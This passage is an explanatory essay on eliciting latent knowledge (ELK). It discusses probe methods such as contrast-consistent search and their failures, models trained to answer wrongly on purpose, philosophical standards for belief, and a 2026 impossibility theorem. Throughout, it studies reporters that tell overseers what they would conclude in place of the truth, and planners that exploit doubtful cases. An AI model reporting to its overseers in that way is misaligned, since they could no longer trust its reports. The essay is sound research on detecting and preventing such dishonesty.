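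The Gödelizer is less of a new threat than it seems. It gives the same answers as a human simulator but does extra work to justify them, so training that rewards only the answers would not obviously favor it. The essayist admits that it sounds contrived, though a reporter might learn the trick without explicitly simulating anybody. Gödel's theorem also places no limit on how complicated an interpretation may be. As with the arbitrarily complex mappings of Sutter and colleagues, most of the computation would happen in the reporter itself. The argument does show that engineers can't rule out a human simulator merely by requiring the reporter to translate.

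The two projects are also harder to separate than the essay suggests. The essayist acknowledges that a reporter trained on experts' interpretations might learn to predict what experts would say, including their mistakes. If no expert understands the predictor, the engineers would again be relying on the reporter to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. And a reporter can tell the owner about the theft without doing much science of its own if the predictor has already computed how the theft happens.

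### A consistency test that anything can pass

Researchers could test whether this happens in practice by studying language models. In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe to find a model's knowledge without human labels. They reasoned that knowledge should be consistent in a way that few other things inside a network are.

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's internal activity on each text and adjusts the two sets of recordings separately, to remove the obvious difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the sum, over all questions, of

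[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for assigning both a probability near 0.5. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.0025 when they are 0.95 and 0.05.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy this condition perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has any chosen yes-or-no feature, such as containing the word "the", and 0 if it doesn't. For a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, but its "answer" to every question is whether the question contains "the".

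Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs fall between 0 and 1. Starting from any probe, we can choose some questions and replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions only. This reverses the probe's answers to those questions and leaves the loss unchanged, provided we make a small correction so that the loss treats 0 and 1 alike. So for any set of answers, some probe gives those answers and has the same loss as the original.

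The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. To give opposite outputs for the two texts, a probe for "the" has to combine the presence of "the" with the final "Yes" or "No". This is the same XOR pattern that the linear decoder failed on in the case of the prankster, so a linear probe can work only if the network has already computed the combination. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training produces bad probes in practice.

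In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, read film reviews, and the probes had to classify each as positive or negative. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods for finding groups in data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, also mostly picked up the random words.

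No real dataset is likely to contain such words, so the researchers next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes then predicted whether Alice thought the review was positive, regardless of the review itself. This result could have other explanations. The prompt said that everybody copies Alice's answers, so her opinion was a likely continuation of "I think it is". Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

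In a subtler version, the prompt conveyed Alice's opinion only through examples in which she misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still found the right answer. In another test, accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. That instruction shouldn't affect a method that reads the model's knowledge.

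Probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the models did represent the right answers. The unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent, which was sometimes not the right answer. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than expected from their accuracies, although PCA doesn't use consistency. The consistency condition therefore apparently contributed little even when CCS found the right answers.

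Farquhar and colleagues expected more elaborate consistency conditions to run into similar trouble, because a capable language model probably represents the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features with this kind of consistency, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many, because representing the views of political groups, famous people and the superstitious helps a model predict internet text. In a post about their paper, they gave a 70% probability that unsupervised methods based on consistency would not be directly helpful.

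In the SmartVault, a guard could play the role of Alice. The predictor might track his beliefs to forecast when he will raise the alarm. Because he is right about clumsy thefts, a reporter could learn to read out his beliefs without the engineers noticing.

These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, and unsupervised methods have since achieved more. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. The paper cites the objection that prominent features other than truth can satisfy consistency conditions, but its results don't answer it. Matching human supervision shows that a method brings out a useful ability, but a method that succeeds on tasks where truth happens to be prominent can still fail on tasks where another feature is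 more prominent.

*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised* still lists this as a likely problem for most unsupervised methods, and for methods that train on easy questions and are meant to generalise to hard ones. One hope it describes is to combine the two approaches, using unsupervised methods to find several candidate predictors on hard questions and labels on easy questions to identify the truthful one. In the toy predictor, the unsupervised methods would find both readings, but the easy labels couldn't distinguish between them because both readings fit every label.

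CCS remains fragile. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS usually beat chance when the model's context held no earlier conversation, but after a long conversation it usually did worse than chance on questions relevant to that conversation.

### Standards for calling something a belief

Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but not on negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they tested the probes on negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the training included other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that matched truth only on sentences of the original kind.

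Adding negations to a dataset is an easy way to separate truth from some of the properties that correlate with it, but others are harder to separate. Researchers can only use statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe might be detecting either of these properties rather than truth.

This is why Herrmann and Levinstein want a candidate for belief to meet all four of their standards. *Accuracy* requires it to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. *Coherence* requires it to handle negations, rewordings and combinations of sentences properly. Coherence alone would be too weak, since a list of everything true in some imaginary world is coherent. *Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for cities, plants and numbers. They mention weak evidence that current models fall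 short, because the internal direction that marks truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output.

The accuracy standard resembles Donald Davidson's *principle of charity*, which he thought every interpreter needs: to understand a stranger, an interpreter has to assume that most of what the stranger believes is true. But she can judge truth only by her own beliefs. If the owner applied the principle to every case, she would arrive at the human simulator, which makes the predictor agree with her about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by requiring accuracy only on settled questions.

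Together the standards exclude many bad readings, but it is less clear that they exclude the one that most concerns ELK researchers. Suppose a language model represents what a well-informed person would say. This representation would be accurate on every settled question, reasonably coherent, and applicable to all subjects, and using it would help the model predict text that people wrote. It would differ from the model's own representation of the facts only where well-informed people are wrong, and researchers have no labels for those cases.

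### Models that are wrong on purpose

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) obtained a more encouraging result in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" (not the Alice discussed earlier) and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, the first digit of Bob's sums is one too high, so he accepts 45 + 32 = 87. They trained one "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, 96 in all.

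They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer was the correct one, so a probe could have learned to detect either the truth or what the model was about to output. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows which of the two it learned. This is the same ambiguity as in the toy predictor, but in a real network.

Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

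share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. If the floor is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.90, a probe that scores 0.80 recovers 75% of the gap between them.

The best method recovered 89% of the gap when transferred from Alice's prompts to Bob's. It recovered 75% in the test closest to ELK, in which the researchers trained the probe on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. The probes worked best in the middle layers and generalised less predictably in later ones. So simple probes usually found a representation of the right answer in these models, even when the models produced the wrong one.

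This is good evidence that a probe won't learn just anything that fits its training data. The probes mostly tracked the truth, when they could have tracked the model's output instead.

However, the researchers knew all the answers. They needed them to score the probes, and they say this makes experiments on questions that defeat human experts impractical. A probe that detected what a competent person would say would have scored as well as one that detected the truth, because the two matched on every question. The researchers also trained the models to give correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made the truth easier to find than it would be in a predictor trained only to forecast footage.

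### What could make one reading better

David Lewis, replying to Putnam in the 1980s, argued that the world itself makes some interpretations better than others. Being a rabbit is a more *natural* property than being a rabbit before noon and a teapot afterwards, and an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if its words refer to more natural things. Putnam's answer was that a theory of naturalness is just more sentences, which also need interpreting. Lewis said that the constraint applies whether or not anybody states it. Engineers can impose a similar constraint with a complexity penalty, which affects the reporter even if the reporter has no word for complexity.

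A preference for simplicity rules out the Gödelizer's readings, as well as a reading on which "there" means "u is on" until Friday and "v is on" from then on. It doesn't help us choose between u and v, which are equally simple. It could do harm with an alien predictor, because human concepts may be complicated in the predictor's terms. This happened in the Game of Life example, where the penalty favoured the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a counterexample in which a bad reporter is obfuscated but still simpler than direct translation. Lewis's reply helps ELK only if what is natural to people is also reasonably simple for the predictor.

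A second approach, which settles the toy case, is to ask what each internal state does. The unit v controls the forecast directly, as a state that means "the camera shows a diamond" should. If u affects the forecast only when somebody is about to knock the screen over, it behaves as a state that means "the diamond is there" should. An interpretation that swapped the two meanings would get these causal facts wrong, even if it agreed with all the training labels.

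But a causal role may not be stable or unique. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* also reports that altering a model's internal representations could have opposite effects on its behaviour at different points in a conversation. Two things can also share a causal structure. The Alignment Forum essay notes that a model of the solar system with its labels removed might pass for a model of an atom. It suggests looking at history. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846, and engineers might similarly watch a network during training and record which data gave rise to each new internal feature. This could help them choose between readings that fit the finished network equally well. But it assumes that an alien predictor's concepts appear one at a time, in response to data that people can describe,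 and that engineers can track them as they change.

The most optimistic reply is that people and capable predictors will share many concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that different minds tend to arrive at the same *natural abstractions*, because the same summaries of the world are useful to all of them. A diamond stays in one piece, moves as a unit and blocks the view of whatever is behind it, so any system that forecasts footage saves effort by representing it as one object. If Wentworth is right, the intended reading will stand out from the other readings even in a predictor very unlike us.

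ELK already depends on some overlap of this kind. The seven criteria of Christiano and colleagues require the predictor to have a feature that tracks the diamond and improves its forecasts. But two systems can track the same thing for different reasons. A coastguard follows a ship by radar, while an insurer might infer its position from contracts and port fees. They will agree as long as the ship keeps to its schedule. If pirates seize it, the insurer's records will still place the ship on its scheduled route, and a reporter that had learned to read those records would repeat the error with confidence. The reply from shared concepts therefore requires that tracking the diamond be useful to the predictor for roughly the same reasons that it is useful to people. A predictor that tracked every atom separately might have no single feature for the diamond, which would be a case of ontology mismatch.

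## Whether the worst-case problem becomes ill-posed

A problem is ill-posed if nothing settles what would count as a solution. The sceptic can argue that any serious doubt about what predictors know makes worst-case ELK ill-posed:

1. A worst-case solution must succeed with every possible predictor.
2. Whether a training strategy succeeds with a predictor depends on what that predictor knows.
3. For some possible predictors, there is no fact about what they know.
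4. So for some possible predictors, there is no fact about whether a given strategy succeeds.
5. So there is no fact about whether a given strategy is a worst-case solution.

The demand for a worst-case solution helps the sceptic a good deal. A worst-case method has to work with every possible predictor, including peculiar ones that nobody will ever train, so the sceptic can raise a difficult case just by imagining it. An engineer who wanted a method only for today's models could ignore such cases.

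However, step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. A worst-case solution has to work with every predictor, so a strategy that clearly fails with one is not a solution, even if it's debatable whether it succeeds with others. Christiano and colleagues say that every approach they had examined clearly fails with at least one predictor.

The argument is a problem only for a strategy whose reporters pass every clear test but give wrong answers where people could dispute whether the predictor knew better. A true answer in such a case isn't a failure, whether or not the predictor knew it. Christiano and colleagues had found no strategy that passed every clear test, and would have been delighted to find one, even with this problem.

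### Counting only clear failures

They handle the remaining doubt by rejecting a strategy only when it clearly fails. If the best case the breaker can find leaves people unsure whether the model made a mistake, the strategy survives.

*Supervaluationism*, a philosophical theory of vague words that Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, makes this rule more exact. Under this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. For example, a railway might reasonably count a train as late after three minutes or after ten. A train two hours behind schedule is late on any reasonable cutoff, and one that arrives on time is late on none. If a train is five minutes behind schedule, "the train is late" is true on the first cutoff but false on the second, so overall it is neither true nor false.

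"Knows" could work in the same way. Suppose there are two acceptable tests of whether a predictor knows about thefts behind a screen. One is how accurately a linear decoder can tell these thefts from quiet nights. The other is how often the predictor forecasts an empty pedestal when the plan has somebody knock the screen over after a theft. Either test can use any pass mark from 80% to 95%. Here are invented scores for three predictors:

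| | Tracker | Copycat | Muddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the linear decoder | 99% | 50% | 97% |
| Forecasts of an empty pedestal | 99% | 1% | 40% |
| Does it know about the thefts? | Yes | No | Neither true nor false |

If Tracker's reporter says the diamond is safe, it clearly fails, because Tracker knows otherwise under every acceptable definition of knowledge. Copycat doesn't know under any of them, so nothing its reporter says counts as a failure. Muddle knows under the decoder test but not under the forecast test, so by the rule its reporter can't fail either.

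This replaces the sceptic's second premise, that success depends on exactly what each predictor knows. Success now depends only on what each predictor knows under every acceptable definition of "knows", which can be definite even when the word is vague.

The rule is actually more lenient than supervaluationism. Write F(s, p, d) for "strategy s fails with predictor p on definition d". The rule rejects a strategy if

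∃p ∀d F(s, p, d),

which means that a single predictor makes it fail on every definition. For a supervaluationist, it is already true that the strategy fails somewhere if

∀d ∃p F(s, p, d),

which allows a different predictor for each definition. Suppose a strategy gives wrong answers only with Muddle and with another predictor, Tangle, which forecasts the empty pedestal perfectly but stores the theft in a form that no linear decoder can read. On the decoder test the strategy fails with Muddle, and on the forecast test it fails with Tangle. Everyone who used "knows" precisely would agree that the strategy fails with some predictor, and they would disagree only about which. The clear-cases rule would still let it through.

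### How clear is "clear"?

The rule depends on a list of acceptable definitions, and that list is itself vague. A predictor that scores 96% on both tests clearly knows about the thefts if the highest acceptable pass mark is 95%. Somebody who thinks 97% is also acceptable will call the same predictor a doubtful case. Supervaluationists have this difficulty with every vague word. For example, nobody can say exactly which cutoffs for "late" are acceptable.

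This matters little to the breaker, who can use Tracker and avoid borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues also require either player to make an argument more precise on request. If nobody could make a vague counterexample more precise, they would take that as a sign that their intuitions had gone further than they could justify.

The builder is in a weaker position because she has to show that no clear failures exist, which requires knowing where the clear cases stop. She can avoid that question by aiming for more than the rule requires, namely a reporter that gives the right answer whenever the predictor knows it on *any* acceptable definition. That would cover Muddle and Tangle as well. As long as every definition counted as acceptable is a sensible definition of knowledge, this requires much less than Demski's L-knowledge, which could include how a coin landed in another country. It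 leaves open whether anyone could train such a reporter.

Christiano expects that researchers' strategies will one day work in all the obvious cases, and that they will then have to argue about complicated border cases. He has a hunch that the progress needed to reach that point will mostly resolve the ambiguity.

### Losing the diamond in a doubtful case

A theft harms the owner just as much even if philosophers disagree about what her predictor knew. If the diamond has been stolen and Muddle's reporter outputs that it is safe, the strategy still passes the test.

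Christiano and colleagues argue that ambiguity is less dangerous than this. If the future is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive, healthy and happy. Once that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong. People can therefore avoid any plan that leads to unclear cases, without needing an AI to answer correctly in them. ARC also hopes to use clear answers to narrow questions as a basis for rewarding AI systems that keep people's immediate surroundings understandable while the rest of the world gets stranger.

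We can also often ask a clear question in place of an ambiguous one. Suppose someone replaces a chair within a minute, one tiny piece at a time. People could argue about whether it is still the same chair, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The owner can learn that someone has tampered with the chair without settling whether it is still the same one.

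All of this helps with questions that have no clear answer. In Muddle's case the question has a clear answer, since the diamond is in a robber's pack. The only doubt is whether the predictor knows this, and the reporter can say "it's safe" without signaling that doubt. If it does, the owner can't tell that the case is doubtful, so she can't avoid it.

Even a perfect reporter would miss some losses. *Is ELK enough?*, which describes joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, presents cases in which the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains all the information needed to find it. With some reasonable kinds of predictor, even a direct translator would answer that the diamond is in the vault, wherever it was. ELK was never meant to prevent this, because a reporter can't report what the predictor hasn't computed. Muddle is more frustrating because a simple decoder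 could have warned the owner with 97% accuracy.

### A planner that finds the doubtful cases

The planner searches through many plans and keeps the ones that pass its checks, so a kind of plan that is rare overall can become common among those it keeps. Doubtful cases may therefore be too common for the owner to accept the risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner finds 10,000 plans whose predicted footage people would rate highly. On a quiet night, 1,000 of them keep the diamond safe and 9,000 are disguised thefts. The predictor clearly knows about 8,990 of the thefts, but it is doubtful whether it knows about the other ten. The reporter commits no clear failures, so it rejects the 8,990, but it approves the ten doubtful thefts along with the safe plans. On another night, a professional gang attacks, and only ten plans keep the diamond safe.

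| | Quiet night | Professional gang |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plans | 1,000 | 10 |
| Thefts the predictor clearly knows about | 8,990 | 8,990 |
| Doubtful thefts | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of theft if the planner picks any highly rated plan | 90% | 99.9% |
| Chance of theft if it picks any approved plan | 1% | 50% |

The reporter helps a great deal on the quiet night. On the night of the attack, it leaves the owner with only even odds of choosing a safe plan, even though doubtful thefts make up only about one in a thousand of the highly rated plans. The odds depend on the number of doubtful thefts relative to the number of safe plans, and safe plans may be scarce when the owner most needs one.

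These figures are for a planner that chooses at random among the approved plans. A real planner would choose the plan with the best score. If a picture of the diamond looks slightly better on camera than the diamond does, the planner could pick a doubtful theft every time, even on the quiet night.

In the discussion of ARC's announcement, Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry about the word "same". Whether something is the same diamond may depend on how people think about diamonds, though people might assume it is a fact about the diamond alone. If it does, a search for good plans may turn up cases in which the details of how people think about diamonds matter, even if the planner isn't trying to exploit a vague word.

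The owner could reduce this risk by training several reporters in different ways and treating a plan as a problem if any of them reported tampering, which Christiano and colleagues say they would do in practice. One reporter might catch the thefts that a linear decoder can read, and another might catch those that affect the forecasts. If only two of the ten doubtful thefts got past all the reporters, the risk on the night of the attack would fall from 50% to 17%. If the extra reporters also raised false alarms about half of the safe plans, the risk would rise to 29%.

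She could also reverse the burden of proof and approve a plan only if the predictor clearly knows that the diamond *is* safe. But then she needs a reporter that can report how firmly the predictor knows something, which is a question about the predictor rather than the vault. Under the first informal criterion, a failure is clear only if the question is about something out in the world, so the clear-cases rule would not penalise a reporter for answering this question wrongly.

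Nobody has measured how many doubtful plans a real planner would find, or how well they would score. The objection shows that a strategy could satisfy the clear-cases rule and still be unsafe to use, but it doesn't show that the problem is ill-posed, since the rule is as definite as before.

### A predictor without diamonds

Christiano and colleagues encountered the problem of ontology mismatch while considering one of their most ambitious strategies. Engineers would search for the changes to people's picture of the world that would best help people predict the footage. People would then adopt the improved picture and use it to label examples they could not understand before. The breaker objected that the best picture might not include diamonds or robbers at all, in which case people could use it to label only the footage.

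The sceptic can ask the breaker whether a predictor needs a concept of a diamond to know where the diamond is. If so, a predictor without the concept knows nothing about diamonds, so no answer about them can be a clear failure, and the breaker's case would refute nothing. If not, someone has to explain what the predictor's knowledge consists in.

The Game of Life example suggests an explanation. The predictor assigns probabilities to possible cell-by-cell histories of the whole grid and discards those that don't fit new observations. People infer objects from their block counts, such as a "D", which has five live cells and drifts diagonally. But no part of the predictor's state stands for a D.

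When someone asks whether there is a D in a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator looks up D's pattern in its table and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain the pattern there. The human simulator takes the block counts from each history, works out how confident a person who saw them would be, and averages the results. With invented numbers:

| History | Probability | Is D's pattern there? | A person's confidence, from the counts |
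|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 95% |
| 2 | 20% | Yes | 95% |
| 3 | 30% | No, but another pattern gives the same counts | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | No | 5% |

The direct translator gives 60% and the human simulator gives 86%. It seems fair to say that the predictor knew the better answer. Its forecasts for the first two histories would change without those five cells. The table supplies only the meaning of "D", not the information needed to answer the question.

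In this case the knowledge is present and only needs translating. Christiano and colleagues compare the general problem to receiving the source code for a simulation of our universe. People might need thousands of years to discover its rules themselves, but once they found the true match between the code and everyday objects, they might quickly see that it was right. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is only an intuition until someone can describe how people would recognise the match.

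They also chose the Game of Life because the right answer is clear there. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* makes the example harder by removing the phrase book. Scientists see only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they fired independently, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of time steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists suppose that something they call a "glider" travels between the sensors, and look for whatever in the predictor explains the excess.

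Gliders may not explain all of the excess, so the scientists have to choose a threshold, and might require a glider to account for at least 99.9% of it. This settles the ordinary cases. But a glider might hit some debris, start to fall apart, and then hit a second piece that happens to repair it. The Alignment Research Center says this is probably not a glider, unless such collisions were common enough in the training data to pass the threshold. So "glider" can be vague even for a predictor that tracks every cell perfectly, though not when a glider crosses empty space.

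Other mismatches are less favourable to the breaker. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about the spread of ideas, without reference to what individual people believe or want. They think someone could translate its principles into predictions about individuals. But no translation can recover a particular molecule's position from a model that tracks only the temperature of a gas. Likewise, if a predictor ends up in the same internal state whether or not the diamond is in the vault, it contains no knowledge of whether the diamond is there.

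Sometimes a question is ambiguous because the human concept is flawed, even though the AI knows exactly what happened. Suppose people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should probably say that there was miasma, but if somebody poisoned them, it should probably say that there wasn't. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a case about miasma as a convincing counterexample, because the human theory is too crude to support unambiguous statements.

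Mismatches are hardest to judge when they are messy, with the predictor's internal representations neither finer nor coarser than our concepts and perhaps not resembling concepts at all. Christiano and colleagues worry about these cases far more than about a predictor that represents the world as atoms. Whether a predictor with messy representations knows about the diamond could depend on how much translation we allow, which is the same question that came up with decoders.

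### What each sceptical claim does to the problem

If knowledge comes in degrees, ELK needs a threshold for what counts as knowledge. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 makes more things count, so the problem gets harder, and any solution for 0.6 is also a solution for 0.9. Engineers can therefore start with a high threshold and work down. If knowledge is measured on several scales and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other, engineers can start with what the predictor knows well on all of them. Degrees of knowledge thus turn ELK into a family of problems, but each one is well posed.

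If knowledge is relative to a class of decoders, ELK needs a parameter for that class. Fixing the class would make the worst case too easy, because a large enough predictor could encode everything in a form the decoders can't read and so count as knowing nothing. The class therefore has to grow with the predictor. Christiano suggests a budget of this kind, in which the reporter might be allowed, for example, 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. The limits on running time and training in the original problem statement do something similar. This argument gives engineers a reason to choose one class of decoders over another, though it doesn't prove that such a budget is the right measure of knowledge.

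Indeterminacy could be a more serious problem, because it would leave the reporter no single correct translation to learn. Under the clear-cases rule, a reporter would fail only if its answer were wrong on every equally good interpretation of the predictor. If one of those interpretations always agreed with what a human would conclude, the human simulator could never fail. The simplest training strategy would then count as a solution, so ELK would be trivial.

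To reach this conclusion, the sceptic has to show that the competing interpretations fit all the facts, not just those the engineers have. *ELK Thought Dump* uses the philosophers' idea of a *radical interpreter*, an imaginary being who has all the information needed to interpret a language but doesn't yet understand it. Unlike the engineers, she knows what really happened in the vault. In the toy predictor with units u and v, she could see that u is off whenever the diamond is gone and that v is on whenever the camera shows a diamond. If she read v as "the diamond is there", she would have to attribute a false belief to the predictor on the night of the successful theft, with no error in its forecasts to justify it. The engineers can't rule out that reading from their labels, but this is because they lack evidence. The interpretations involving eggs and rabbit parts might remain possible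 even for the interpreter. That indeterminacy is the easiest to defend, but it is harmless because it doesn't change any of the answers. Nobody has given an argument that a realistic predictor has the kind of indeterminacy that would make ELK trivial.

If a network's knowledge is a useful fiction, we can judge claims about it only by the network's behaviour. A reporter is still wrong if it denies a theft that we need to mention to predict what the predictor will forecast when the screen falls. The problem therefore remains well-posed, but it covers fewer cases because it excludes thefts that no forecast would ever reveal. The owner presumably cares about those thefts at least as much as about the others.

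The clear-cases rule also helps explain Christiano's remark that vagueness is a bigger problem for impossibility proofs. A counterexample to a particular strategy needs only one predictor, and the breaker can choose one that obviously knows. An impossibility proof needs a clear failure for every strategy, including those nobody has thought of. It therefore needs a case that is too hard for any reporter but in which the predictor still clearly knows, and it isn't obvious that such a case exists. If translating the predictor's state took an astronomical amount of computation, no reporter could do it, but the harder the translation is, the easier it is to argue that the predictor doesn't know the answer. When Demski suggested that arbitrarily complex translations would make ELK intractable, Christiano replied that he knew of no case that seemed impossible, and that if someone found one he would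 want to refine the problem statement. The 2026 impossibility theorem relies on a formal statement of the problem, so it depends on whether the definitions in that statement capture what people mean by "knows".

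## Fixing a definition by stipulation, and an impossibility theorem

Researchers who want to prove something about ELK can stipulate a meaning for "knows" instead of finding out what it already means, as mathematicians did with "continuous", a word people had long used loosely. A stipulated definition can't be false, because it is only a decision about how to use a word, but it can be a bad choice if it leaves out what made people care about the word.

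*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens, June 2026) stipulates definitions of an agent's beliefs and of reporting them honestly. It then proves that a broad class of training strategies can't guarantee an honest agent.

### A diagram of who can see what

A *causal influence diagram* is a Bayes net in which arrows represent causal influence and some variables belong to an agent. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what the agent does, and utility variables measure how well it does. The diagram gives a probability for each chance variable given its causes but doesn't specify how the agent makes its decisions. A *policy* does this by giving the probability of each decision given what the agent observes.

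One of the paper's examples is a weather reporter. In this version, which adds some invented details, an AI system reports whether it is raining and a developer scores the reports. The AI has a radar that is never wrong, and it can tell whether the garden sprinkler is on. The developer sees only her office window, which gets wet from rain or from the sprinkler. If the window is wet, she concludes that it is raining, and she gives the AI one point for a report that matches her conclusion.

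In the diagram, arrows run from rain to the radar, from rain and the sprinkler to the window, and from the window to the developer's conclusion. The AI's report depends on the radar and the sprinkler. The AI's score depends on the report and the developer's conclusion.

The window is *observable* and rain is *latent*, because the developer can see the window but not the rain. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking, so rain would still be latent for the developer even if the AI represented it in the most obvious way possible. If she can't interpret the AI, its beliefs are latent for her too, so she can't reward it directly for reporting them.

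In the paper, an *agent* is a map from changes in the world to policies, rather than a single policy. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes it as a mechanism that takes in an intervention on the world and returns a policy. The agent therefore includes what the AI would do if, for example, somebody left the sprinkler on all week. An agent is *robustly capable* over a set of changes if its policy under each change is optimal for the given utility.

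Friedl and colleagues then give the agent a causal influence diagram of its own. This represents what the agent believes, and it may differ from the true diagram. They can now define two properties of an answer y to a question about a variable Y:

- The answer is *truthful* if Y really is y.
- The answer is *honest* if y is the agent's best guess, so that P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′. Here P is the probability in the agent's own model, and o is what the agent observes.

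They illustrate the difference with two football referees who are honest but make calls that aren't truthful. One trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, and makes a wrong offside call on a rare occasion when they are mistaken. The other's linesmen are always right, but he overrules a correct call because he thinks they have been bribed.

A solution to ELK is then a training strategy for producing a robustly capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about latent variables. This is stricter than the 2021 problem statement, which counts only clear failures. If an agent gives sun a 40% chance, rain 35% and fog 25%, the only honest answer is "sun", though nobody would say the agent *knew* that it was sunny. The definition needs no threshold for knowledge because an honest answer is the agent's best guess.

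### Two agents that training cannot separate

Developers can't reward honesty, but they can reward true answers when they can check them. An agent that gets a point for each true answer does best by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones. The main condition is that the agent's observations determine the answer with certainty. The weather reporter's radar meets this condition, but linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't.

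Their main theorem concerns what happens outside training. They show that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The formal version has three conditions:

- The training objective rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under any of the conditions used in training, but makes some under at least one other condition.
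- The strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training. For all the developers know, it might output any of them.

When these hold, the strategy may output an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator would conclude. This is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

Suppose that the sprinkler is always off during training and always on afterwards.

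| | Is it raining? | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, sprinkler off | Yes | "rain" | "rain" | rain |
| Training, sprinkler off | No | "dry" | "dry" | dry |
| Afterwards, sprinkler on | Yes | "rain" | "rain" | rain |
| Afterwards, sprinkler on | No | "dry" | "rain" | rain |

In training, both agents give the same reports and get full marks, so the developer can't use their scores to tell them apart. Their reports can differ once the sprinkler is on. If it rains on 30% of days, the honest agent is then right every day but agrees with the developer on only 30% of days, while the simulator agrees with her every day and is right on 30%.

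The general proof works the same way. It starts with an agent that is optimal at matching the evaluator under every possible change to the world. In training, matching the evaluator and telling the truth have the same optimal policies, so this agent is also optimal at telling the truth there. A strategy that might output any agent that is optimal at telling the truth in training might therefore output this one. In the paper's more practical example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. His labels may all be right in training, but he would miss a carefully hidden flaw, and so would an AI that had learned to predict his labels.

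Another theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. Suppose the sprinkler is on for 10% of training days, whatever the weather. The developer is then wrong on the 7% of days when the sprinkler is on and it isn't raining. The AI can see the sprinkler, so a simulator scores 100% and an honest agent scores 93%. Every robustly capable agent is therefore dishonest. This result holds only if the AI can predict the mistakes. If it couldn't see the sprinkler, then on a day with a clear radar it would expect the developer to conclude "rain" only 10% of the time, so "dry" would still be its best answer and her mistakes would do no harm.

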